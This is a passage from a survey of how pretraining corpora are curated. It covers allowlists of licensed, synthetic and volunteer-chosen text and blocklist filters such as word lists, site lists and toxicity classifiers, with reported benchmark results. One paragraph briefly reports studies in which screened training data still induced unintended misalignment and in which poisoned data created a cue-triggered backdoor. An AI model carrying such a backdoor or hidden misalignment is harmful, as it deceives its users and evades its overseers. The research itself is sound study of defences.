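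The biggest gap is on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a description of an activity such as washing a car. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that performance on this test depends most on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile. Researchers, public bodies and programmers often publish under open licences, but bloggers seldom do. Filtering by licence alone therefore unintentionally filters by subject too.

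The 1.7-billion-parameter models differed only in their training text, so the text must explain the differences in their results. But licence filtering changed both the attribute used to select pages and the default for pages without a known licence, whereas FineWeb did not select by licence. A blocklist based on the same attribute might remove only pages whose owners had objected to AI training. It would keep most blogs, and the gap on HellaSwag would probably be smaller. Kandpal and colleagues did not train a model on such a corpus.

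The cleaned Common Pile holds only about 460 billion tokens, so even the first Comma model trained on much of it several times. The second trained on the same mixture for twice as long, repeating some sources up to 16 times. For comparison, Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3 on the same 11 tests.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger openly licensed collection from the French company Pleias. It contains about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, drawn from government documents, digitized books and newspapers, science, code, a few large websites and the database Wikidata. The collection barely overlaps with the usual web corpora. The team found less than 2% of the pages from FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains in their own collection.

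For old books and newspapers, Langlais and colleagues relied on established libraries and archives to confirm that copyright had expired, or checked the author's dates themselves. For research papers, they relied mainly on the licence records in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. Kandpal and colleagues accepted nearly the same licences but had rejected OpenAlex because its records are unreliable, so the two teams approved different text.

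Langlais and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model on about 1 trillion tokens from the corpus, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus plus three passes over a filtered part of it. The larger model did about as well as Google's Gemma 3 1B at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in many languages (79.7% against 79.9%). It did worse at choosing the right ending for a short story (52.6% against 59.4%) and at identifying causes and effects (54.1% against 59.3%), two tests on which guessing would score 50%. The models differ in much besides their data, so the comparison is loose, but Comma showed a similar weakness in common sense.

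Several later projects have extended the approach:

- For *Anchored Decoding* (2026), researchers trained TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile alone. It was the best open model of its size on their language tests, though weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Comma models.
- Gienapp (2025), in *The German Commons*, presents 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German from 41 sources.
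- *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus of 211 billion tokens that produced better models than other permissively licensed corpora did, with a lead that grew with model size. Its makers relaxed the rule, however, by adding text that they judged to carry little legal risk although it had no express open licence.

### Text written to teach

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to train on text chosen for its teaching value. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its training data consisted of 6 billion tokens of "textbook quality" material selected from the web and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the HumanEval problems on the first try, a high score for such a small model at the time.

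The next model, phi-1.5, was the same size as phi-1 but was trained on a wider range of subjects and no ordinary web pages. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, chose 20,000 topics and had a language model write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like prose on science, daily activities and how people think. They added phi-1's training data, which included 6 billion tokens of selected code, the only material written by people. The model made several passes over this data, for a total of 150 billion training tokens.

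In this kind of allowlist, developers approve topics and instructions, and a language model then writes the documents. The web still influences these documents indirectly, because the models that write them have learned from web pages. Li and colleagues also put samples of web text into their instructions to make the output more varied.

For comparison, they trained a model of the same design, phi-1.5-web-only, on 95 billion tokens of filtered web text and code. (They scored HellaSwag differently from Kandpal and colleagues, so Llama 2 has a different result here.)

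| Test | phi-1.5 | phi-1.5-web-only | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 73.4 | 60.4 | 69.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 75.6 | 66.6 | 76.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 37.6 | 30.9 | 45.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.6 | 74.3 | 78.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 47.6 | 47.8 | 57.1 |

The WinoGrande result suggests that a model trained only on approved text can still learn common sense if some of that text is written to teach it. But on HellaSwag, training on 20 billion tokens of textbook prose gave no advantage over training on web pages. Llama 2 scored higher on that test, but it is more than five times as large, so its lead may be due as much to size as to data.

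These results don't show how an allowlist compares with a blocklist, because Li and colleagues had also selected the web text for quality. The gains come from the content of the synthetic text, which is largely explanations, exercises and answers. These resemble the tests far more than ordinary web pages do.

Factual recall was the main weakness. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) trained an experimental model with 13 billion parameters on synthetic text alone, repeating each source more than 20 times. It scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on competition mathematics than an earlier phi model trained on both web and synthetic text, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A second model, trained on text that was half web pages rewritten by a language model, scored only 7.7 points lower than the earlier model on TriviaQA.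 Models trained only on synthetic text also made up more false statements.

The earlier phi model had used older synthetic data, which makes that comparison less clear. Abdin and colleagues made a closer comparison in a set of shorter runs, holding a quarter of the training mixture fixed and varying the rest. When the rest combined synthetic text with filtered web pages, the model scored 9.9 points higher on TriviaQA than when the rest was all synthetic, but 3.9 lower on MMLU and 4.7 lower on competition mathematics. A likely explanation is that textbooks cover general principles, while trivia questions are about particular people, places and dates, which are scattered across millions of ordinary pages.

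Abdin and colleagues therefore put web text back, so the phi series no longer tested whether a model can do without the open web. The finished phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 40% were synthetic, 15% came from filtered web pages and 15% from rewritten web pages. Most of the remainder was code, with some academic papers and books.

*It's All Training* (2026), from Pleias and several universities, returns to fully synthetic training but chooses the facts before generating the text. The researchers started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them on Wikipedia's own lists of its most important subjects. They had language models turn passages from these articles into questions, reasoning and answers, producing nearly 80 billion tokens. About a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that models trained on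 the data would not learn to answer everything confidently.

The paper compares a 600-million-parameter model trained on this synthetic corpus with two similar models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational PDF documents. All three had about the same amount of training, and the Wikipedia and PDF models also received some instruction tuning. The model trained on the synthetic corpus scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. This is good evidence that rewriting approved text as questions and answers helps, but not that approved sources work better than broad web text, since the other two corpora were also curated. The model still did poorly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the paper attributes to the limited set of starting articles.

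### Sites chosen by speakers of the language

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers assembled ROOTS, the corpus used to train the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. The developers relied on people's knowledge of their own languages. Hackathons held with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, produced a documented list of 252 sources. Volunteers also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range of the English, Spanish and Chinese text. Together with the home pages of the listed sources, these made 614 domains.

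The team searched for the sites' pages in 18 Common Crawl snapshots instead of crawling the sites themselves. They found nothing usable for 75 of the domains. After cleaning, they dropped every site with less than 2 megabytes of text, which left 147 web collections. They combined these with existing datasets and code. Native speakers helped choose the cleaning steps for each collection.

This selection supplied 62% of the finished 1.6-terabyte corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, the web crawl that Kandpal and colleagues used as a baseline. Laurençon and colleagues say they added it because the approved sources provided only about two thirds of the text that the computing budget called for, and because leaving out web crawls would have made BLOOM hard to compare with earlier models, which had relied heavily on them. Native speakers set cutoffs for filtering the crawl, including one for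 words common in pornographic spam. After filtering, the English crawl text still contained more of the listed words than the English text from approved sources.

Only part of BLOOM's training data therefore came from approved sources, so its results are hard to attribute to them. In *Understanding BLOOM*, Dakle, Rallabandi and Raghavan (2022) tested its smaller versions and found them no better than GPT-2, an older English model, and sometimes worse, even on tasks involving several languages. On the grammar test run by Langlais and colleagues, a 560-million-parameter BLOOM scored 68.3%, while their own smaller model scored 77.4%. Much of this weakness may come from training a small model on 46 human languages.

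Volunteers could approve only text that they could find. The corpus holds over 1,300 gigabytes of text in European and Asian languages but only 0.4 gigabytes in African languages, even though Masakhane was involved.

### Harm in approved text

A source can meet one criterion for approval and fail another. Public-domain books, for example, are free of copyright restrictions, but most are old and contain the prejudices of their time. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied 13 collections of books and newspapers from Common Corpus in nine languages, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries.

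Ordinary toxicity classifiers work badly on historical text. Arnett and colleagues tried one trained on modern web text, and it gave high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or with words such as "army" and "fear". Word lists have a similar problem. In one collection of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal.

They therefore defined five categories of harm suited to such texts:

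- bias about race or origin
- bias about gender or sexuality
- religious bias
- bias about disability
- violence and abuse

Each passage receives a score from 0 to 3 in every category. A neutral mention of a stereotype or a violent act scores 0, implied bias scores 1, openly stated bias scores 2, and promoting hatred or calling for violence scores 3. The researchers scored 15 passages by hand, used them to choose and instruct a language model, Llama 3.1, and had it score 2 million more.

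Most passages scored 0 in every category. Violence was the most common problem, partly because the model flagged almost any description of a violent event. In each of the other categories, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. Between 0 and 3% of passages received the top score of 3, depending on the collection and category. Even these small shares amount to a great deal of text in a corpus of this size.

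Scoring everything with Llama would be slow, so Arnett and colleagues trained a smaller classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of the scored passages. Celadon is more than 40 times faster. On 133,000 passages held back from training, its accuracy was between 70% and 75% in each category, after weighting to stop the many harmless passages from dominating the result. Accuracy here means agreement with Llama's scores, which had been checked against only 15 human-scored passages. Arnett and colleagues planned to add warnings to mildly toxic passages and rewrite the worst, since deleting them would remove too much scarce public-domain text. They did not train a language model to see whether this reduced harmful output.

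The problem may affect Comma too. Kandpal and colleagues screened their pre-1929 books with toxicity classifiers trained on modern online comments, the kind least reliable on old prose, but these books made up only about 1% of Comma's training text. Open licences also don't keep out dual-use knowledge. The largest collection of research papers in the Common Pile includes about 1.5 million on biology.

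Teaching value and licence can also conflict, because the Common Pile's rule against machine-written text would exclude most of phi-1.5's training data. Curators can handle such conflicts by approving only sources that qualify on every ground. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a permissively licensed collection for a Dutch model, whose contents were chosen by considering usefulness, lawfulness and potential harm together.

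Few researchers have measured how safely models trained on approved sources behave. Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts meant to draw out toxic or biased text and graded the answers by hand. The untuned phi-1.5, trained on textbook-like text, failed on 34 of them, compared with 54 for Llama 2 and 50 for Falcon, both with 7 billion parameters. They attribute the lower failure rate to the absence of web data. However, the test was small, and phi-1.5's own developers graded it. They also compared phi-1.5 with much larger models; a comparison with phi-1.5-web-only would have isolated the effect of the data far better.

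Dakle and colleagues found that the smaller versions of BLOOM produced text at least 17% less toxic than GPT-2 and GPT-3 did. The difference may come from the approved sources, the filtering of the crawl or the mixture of languages. *BLOOM* (2022) reports a preliminary test of social bias in English and French, which gave similar results across the types of bias, but notes that a stronger assessment would need other measures and more languages.

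No one appears to have published a test of toxic output from the Comma models or from those trained on Common Corpus. *It's All Training* reports top safety ratings, but these are an automatic annotator's ratings of the training corpus and do not prove that a model trained on it is harmless.

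## How word lists, site lists and harm classifiers exclude text

Approved sources rarely supply enough text for a large model, so developers who turn to the open web need to exclude its worst pages. Their blocklist filters range from lists of forbidden words to language models that estimate which views a page expresses. The more sophisticated filters consider some context but still remove a lot of harmless text.

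To see how the filters differ, suppose a medical journal publishes a 5,000-word article online about why some patients avoid doctors. In one interview excerpt, a patient repeats a slur that a stranger shouted in a waiting room. The article is harmless and useful, so a good filter would keep it.

### Word lists

The makers of C4 dropped every page that contained any word on a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggested queries. A false match in C4 removes a whole page rather than a single suggestion. The list includes common words such as "sex" as well as slurs, so the filter would almost certainly remove a journal article about sex.

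Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), which held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. Some of this difference probably comes from the rule itself, because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. If listed words appeared at random once in every 10,000 words, a 400-word document would have a 4% chance of removal and a 5,000-word document a 39% chance.

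To find out what C4's word list had removed, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list also removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, and it missed hateful and lewd text that relies on innuendo. They recommend against using such lists to filter web text.

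The looser rule in *From Data to Device*, which allows a few listed words, would keep the journal article, but it would also keep a long racist essay with few slurs.

### Site lists

A site list blocks pages by address. UT1, a well-known list from a university in Toulouse, sorts web domains into categories such as adult content and gambling, and a developer can drop every page from unwanted categories. This takes little computing time because it happens before the text is processed.

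For *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) combined existing lists into a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, aimed at fraudulent, pornographic, violent and gambling sites. To catch sites missing from the list, they scored the words in each page's address, giving more weight to more severe words. They used machine-learned filters only to identify languages, because they worried that using them for anything else would introduce further biases.

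Penedo and colleagues found that commonly used site lists contain many false positives, including popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites. One wrong entry can remove everything that a platform's users have written. Their own list also blocked Wikipedia and arXiv, a large archive of research papers, because they expected developers to combine RefinedWeb with separate copies of such sources, not because the sites were harmful.

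A site list excludes pages by domain, regardless of their content. It keeps a journal article that contains a slur if the journal's domain is unlisted, but removes a copy of the article on a blogging platform that was listed by mistake. It also keeps hateful pages on unlisted domains, however extreme they are.

### Toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers score a page's text rather than its address. Perspective API, a widely used classifier offered as an online service, defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition suits online comments better than web pages, since a calmly written essay arguing that one race is inferior may not be obviously rude. Google's SafeSearch, which hides explicit search results, looks for sexual and violent material instead, so it would probably allow both the essay and the journal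 article.

Whether a toxicity classifier excludes a 5,000-word journal article that quotes an insult depends largely on how much text it scores at a time. The classifier would probably give the quoted sentence a high score if it scored that sentence alone. A filter that deletes toxic sentences would then remove the insult but keep the discussion of it, while a filter that drops any page with a toxic sentence would remove the whole article. If the classifier scored the whole page at once, the article would be more likely to be kept, because the quotation would be a tiny part of the input.

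### Scoring the views that a page expresses

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to detect what a page argues rather than which words it contains. A language model gives a sentence a higher probability when it fits the text before it, so a racist slogan should be more probable after a racist tract than after a recipe. The researchers, at the company Cohere, turned this into a filter:

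1. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of web text, without applying their own filters.
2. They wrote trigger phrases, which are short statements of views they wanted to remove. One was "Antifa is anti-American"; others were about race and immigration.
3. They took the opening of each document *d*, appended a trigger phrase *t*, and had the model compute log *p*(*t* | *d*), the log-likelihood of the phrase given the document. The two together could be at most 384 tokens long.
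4. They dropped the document if its highest score for any phrase exceeded −4. This corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%, presumably an average per token rather than the probability of the whole phrase.

Eleven people at the company then labeled a sample of documents without relying on the scores. "Expository" documents discuss a sensitive subject without promoting harmful views, and "counterspeech" argues against such views.

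| Human label | Proposed for removal | Proposed to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| Expository or counterspeech | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Not harmful | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.6% | 5.9% |

Harmful documents were about 14 times as common among the proposed removals as among the other documents, so the score clearly helps identify them. But fewer than 10% of the proposed removals were harmful. If the proposed removals were the top-scoring tenth of documents, as the paper's description suggests, these rates would imply that the filter catches about 61% of harmful documents.

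The method also did not reliably distinguish discussion of harmful views from support for them. Expository text and counterspeech were about seven times as common among the proposed removals as among the documents to keep. The journal article is this kind of text, although its quotation would affect the score only if it came near the beginning. The article might never have reached this stage, because Ngo and colleagues first applied a word list that removed explicit content and racial slurs. They suggest using a narrower list with their method, which would keep more text that quotes offensive words to explain or oppose them.

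Some mistakes arise because the method scores a page by what could plausibly follow it. With the phrase about Antifa, it removed a newspaper's rules asking readers to comment civilly, perhaps because angry political comments often follow such rules. It also removed an article about Donald Trump's complaints over German car exports.

Ngo and colleagues trained models with 355 million parameters on differently filtered versions of their corpus. They measured the toxicity of the models' output with Perspective API and the models' general ability with LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

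| Training text | Maximum toxicity of output | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Word list only | 0.88 | 62.2% |
| Word list, then likelihood filter | 0.78 | 67.5% |

All these corpora kept text by default, so the results concern what the filters targeted and how strict they were. The drop in toxicity is plausible, but the LAMBADA scores are puzzling. The last corpus is a subset of the second, and it is unclear why removing more text would restore nearly all the accuracy lost with the word list. The paper reports one score per corpus, and chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

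The filter requires a fairly large scoring model, because models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find text related to the phrases. It found harmful text more effectively with phrases about politics than with phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the corpus contained so much news. It may also miss harmful text about events that happened after the scoring model was trained.

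### How far the filters agree

Developers report only part of what they filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted the methods in the 55 reports they examined into eight strategies for dealing with harmful text, and some model families appear under more than one.

| Strategy | What developers do | Model families |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train on established collections such as Wikipedia | 7 |
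| Document seeding | Select web pages by a signal such as Reddit upvotes | 5 |
| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble good examples | 5 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that scores as toxic | 4 |
| Safety policy | Apply the company's own policy on harmful text | 4 |
| Rule-based | Remove text with listed words or other set features | 3 |
| Human in the loop | Have people choose sources or write and label data | 3 |
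| Site blocklist | Remove pages from listed sites | 1 |
| None mentioned | | 10 |

The largest group of models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, have reports that mention no strategy for filtering out harmful text. Many of the other reports are vague. Google's report on Gemma, for instance, mentions "both heuristics and model-based classifiers" without giving details. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have become less interested in filtering pretraining text for harm as they have turned to later stages of training.

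The seven filters compared were two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers. The text about named people came from five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each, all from August 2024.

The two word lists matched different terms. The five most frequent matches for C4's list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Since all the sentences named people, some of the matches for "dick" may have been the name Dick. The other list, a version of the hate speech lexicon Hatebase, most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". At least two of these are ordinary phrases that are not hateful.

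The toxicity classifiers disagreed almost as much. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check, an open-source classifier used to clean The Pile, flagged 2,155, and a fastText classifier used for Dolma flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences, so those two may differ mainly in strictness. But it flagged only 36% of the fastText classifier's sentences, even though the two flagged similar numbers. Profanity-check and the fastText classifier together flagged about 3,900 sentences and agreed on roughly a quarter of them. Both are blocklists, so a difference in defaults can't explain the disagreement. The most likely cause is that their training labels reflect different definitions of toxicity.

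Running several filters together would catch more harmful text, but each would add its own mistakes. In the experiment by Ngo and colleagues, Perspective did not flag most of the text that the likelihood filter removed. Most of that text was harmless, so using both filters to catch more harmful text would also have excluded a lot of harmless text.

### Harm that no filter was built to find

All these detectors miss harms they weren't built to find, a weakness that *Alignment Pretraining* had to work around. Developers who want to exclude weapons-related knowledge, for instance, have to build separate filters for it.

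Checking each document more closely may not be enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend (misalignment). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that once a developer adds clean data, poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue.

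Both studies concern fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. It is unclear how far the results apply to pretraining, where any one set of documents is a tiny part of the data. Still, the second finding is a problem for any filter that checks documents one at a time, because whether a text is harmful can depend on the rest of the corpus.

### Whether an allowlist would do better

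An allowlist can exclude kinds of harmful text that nobody has described. But it lowers the share of harmful text only if harmful pages pass it less often than harmless ones, as the worked example with a million documents showed.

Stranisci and Hardmeier provide some evidence that quality classifiers keep a higher proportion of the sentences flagged by word lists or toxicity classifiers than of sentences overall. A classifier with Wikipedia as its reference set kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of flagged ones. With web pages popular on Reddit as the reference set, the figures were 55% and 69.3%. Filtering therefore increased flagged sentences' share of the text by about 6% in the first case and 26% in the second, in relative terms, whereas random deletion would have left it unchanged.

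One possible reason is that toxic sentences about people tend to appear in news, essays and discussions, which resemble the reference sets more than menus and product listings do. The test is limited because many flagged sentences were probably harmless and all of them named people. It also does not show that approval is a worse default than exclusion, because the classifiers approved text for its quality, and Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test one that approved text for being harmless.

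Quality classifiers also measure quality unreliably, and harmful text may pass one simply because it is written in an encyclopedic style. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compared classifiers' rankings of about 100 web documents with those of a stronger language model, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.37 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 0.02 for DCLM's.

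Approving sources is probably safer than approving pages by their appearance, because an attacker would have to get text into a source that the developer trusts. This is harder than publishing a web page, but still possible on a site like Wikipedia that anyone can edit. The drawback is a shortage of text and gaps in the subjects it covers, as happened with the Common Pile and ROOTS. Source approval also can't guarantee that individually harmless documents will have a harmless effect together.

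### Exclusion in a 2026 pipeline

Developers therefore tend to combine several weak filters. The Beam report, published by the company Reflection in November 2026, describes one such combination in unusual detail. Beam is a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, which anyone can download. Its developers started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies.

They next recorded a set of signals for each page. These include the number of blocked words or phrases on the page, using a list for its language, and the UT1 category of its domain, or −1 if UT1 does not list the domain. This is more flexible than C4's rule because a developer can weigh the signals with other evidence before removing anything. The journal article would have a count of one blocked word, but a developer could still keep it.

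The developers then split the pages into mathematics, code, science and technology, general English, and other languages. They did this before further filtering because standard rules about the form of a page remove a lot of good technical writing. When they tested one common set of these rules on the technical text they had finally chosen, the rules rejected between 80% and 88% of it.

Each group then went through its own series of exclusion rules. To choose them, the developers had a language model grade a sample of pages from 0 to 4 and defined the efficiency of a filter *F* as

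*e*(*F*) = (mean grade of what remains − mean grade before filtering) / share of text removed.

A rule that removes 10% of the text and raises the mean grade from 2.0 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 1, and random deletion has an expected efficiency of 0. A program tried many rules with one or two conditions. Before adopting a rule, the developers looked at the pages each leading candidate would remove. They repeated this until further rules gained too little. A second stage applied quality classifiers to most of the groups.

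| Stage | General English, trillion tokens | All groups except other languages, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After splitting by subject | 100.8 | 111.0 |
| After removing near-copies | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| After exclusion rules | 14.9 | 19.5 |
| After quality classifiers | 6.7 | 9.7 |

The exclusion rules removed 63% of the text that reached them, and the classifiers removed half of the rest. The rules kept pages by default, whereas the classifiers kept general English and science pages only if their quality scores were high enough. Both stages removed text mainly to improve the quality of the data.

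The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering for harm much more briefly. The developers filtered out sexual and other explicit content and removed or masked sensitive personal information. They relied on later training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and they plan to also filter future pretraining data for individual harms.

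## Quality and toxicity filters tested on the same corpus

A pipeline like Beam's applies many filters in turn, so testing the finished model can't isolate the effect of any one of them. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied a quality filter and a toxicity filter separately to the same corpus and trained a model on each result. The quality filter made models better at answering questions and somewhat more prone to toxic output. The toxicity filter had the opposite effects. The team knew of no larger published study of pretraining data at the time, but the models they trained are tiny by current standards, and later work has changed some of the conclusions.

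### How the experiment worked

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, most of them to test filters or sources of text. They trained some on a version of C4 made without the original word-list filter, and others on The Pile, which combines 22 sources.

The paper calls a filter "positively defined" if it describes the text to keep and "negatively defined" if it describes the text to remove, which is close to the distinction between allowlists and blocklists. The positively defined filter was the quality classifier used for Google's models GLaM and PaLM, which compares the words on a page with those in Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Scores run from 0 for the best pages to 1 for the worst, and the team removed pages above a threshold of 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. The negatively defined filter removed pages with a Perspective API toxicity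 score above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. The team also tested C4's word list.

Both classifiers were also run in reverse. The inverse quality filter removed the pages most like Wikipedia and books, and the inverse toxicity filter removed the least toxic pages, those scoring below 0.06.

Each model trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens. C4 without its word-list filter is only slightly larger than that, so a model trained on all of it saw each page roughly once, while a model trained on the strictest quality selection saw each page roughly twice. Stricter filtering therefore meant less variety and more repetition.

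The team then measured three things:

- **Question answering.** They fine-tuned each model on one popular set of questions and tested it on 27 sets, grouped by subject.
- **Toxicity identification.** They fine-tuned each model to recognize toxic text and tested it on three collections of offensive or hateful examples.
- **Toxic generation.** They had each base model continue a set of prompts, without fine-tuning, and scored the continuations with Perspective.

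All the models received the same fine-tuning, so any systematic difference that remained should come from pretraining. Fine-tuning does not erase such differences. In a separate experiment with versions of C4 from four different years, models lost about 0.4 points for each year between their pretraining data and the test data, even after fine-tuning on text from the same period as the test data.

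The table shows percentage changes from a model trained on unfiltered C4. For toxic generation, lower is better.

| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Quality | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
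| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Word list | 79% | not reported | −1.8 | −25.6 |

### Question answering

The mildest quality filter helped most. The strictest one discarded more than half of C4, and the model trained on what remained still scored slightly higher on average than the model trained on unfiltered data, although its score on questions about books was 6.7% lower. The 6.7% figure is uncertain because the books category contains only one test, NarrativeQA, and the team trained only one model per filter.

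The filters' effects must depend on which text they removed, not just how much. Three of them each left about three quarters of C4, but the results were +1.2% for the quality filter, −2.0% for the toxicity filter and −3.1% for the inverse quality filter. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller corpus may have caused the toxicity filter's loss. They did not train a model on C4 with a random quarter removed, so it is unclear how much of the 2.0% came from having less text.

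Later experiments suggest that it is at least part of the cause. The developers of *Dolma* found that toxicity filtering improved their models. They removed individual sentences that their classifiers scored as hateful or sexually explicit, and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. A mild threshold removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text and a very strict one removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Both gave better results than no filter, and the strict one generally did better than the mild one. (The developers chose the mild one anyway, to keep enough text.)

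Two differences between the studies could account for the disagreement. Dolma's filter deleted individual sentences and kept the rest of the page, whereas Longpre and colleagues deleted whole documents. Dolma also has more than 2 trillion tokens of web text, so even strict filtering probably left plenty of fresh text for a short training run, while the models trained on filtered C4 went through the remaining text more than once. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also suggests that removing text does more damage than removing toxicity, since rewording toxic text in a corpus before training made models much less toxic with a negligible effect on other tests.

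The size of C4 may also explain why the mildest quality filter worked best. Nait Saada and colleagues, who always had enough text to avoid repetition, usually got better results from stricter filters. Their reference sets were different, so the comparison is not exact, but the advice to filter mildly for quality now seems to apply mainly to small corpora. It is also uncertain whether developers with very large computing budgets should filter at all. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl than on five filtered versions of it.

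### Recognizing toxic text and producing it

Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but did not eliminate it. When sampled 25 times per prompt, the model trained on unfiltered C4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 41.8% of ordinary prompts and 84.6% of toxic ones. With the strictest filter, these figures fell to 19.8% and 55.0%.

Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the model's outputs, so human raters might find a smaller improvement. A model trained on little of the text that Perspective flags will produce less such text, but it may produce just as much abuse of the kinds that Perspective misses.

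The same filter made models worse at recognizing toxic text. The loss was small except at the strictest setting, where it came mostly from DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to be hard to classify. The score measures how reliably a model ranks toxic examples above harmless ones, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. The strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6 on one part of DynaHate, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, a collection of subtle slights against minority groups. A moderation tool built on a heavily filtered model might therefore do well on some kinds of abuse and badly on others.

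On The Pile, a toxicity filter of about the same strictness reduced toxicity identification by 2.7% and toxic generation by 31.1%. The trade-off therefore also occurs outside C4, though its size depends on the corpus.

A model learns to recognize and write abuse from the same pages, so it makes sense that the two abilities fall together. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should pretrain for good identification and deal with toxic output afterwards. For moderation models, they recommend an inverse toxicity filter, which led to better identification than any ordinary toxicity filter on all four test sets. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports part of this advice, reporting that models trained with more deliberately added toxic text were better at classifying it.

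The quality filter results make the advice to use an inverse toxicity filter less convincing. The paper gives two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, one for comparison with the toxicity filters and one for comparison with the quality filters, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. Percentage changes from the two baselines are therefore not quite comparable. In absolute terms, the average identification score was 90.3 with the strictest quality filter and 90.1 with the inverse toxicity filter. The model trained on quality-filtered data also produced less toxic text than the one trained on inverse-filtered data. A developer who wants a good moderation model may therefore not need to raise the share of abusive text in the corpus.

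The difference between the two baselines also weakens the finding that quality filtering increases toxic generation. The reported increases are 7% to 11%, but they would be roughly 3% to 6% if measured from the other baseline. The inverse quality filter produced a similar increase, which would be odd if text quality were the cause. This suggests that the baseline for this comparison was low by chance. There is still some reason to expect a real effect, because the quality classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested also raised the share of flagged sentences.

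### Why books score high on both measures

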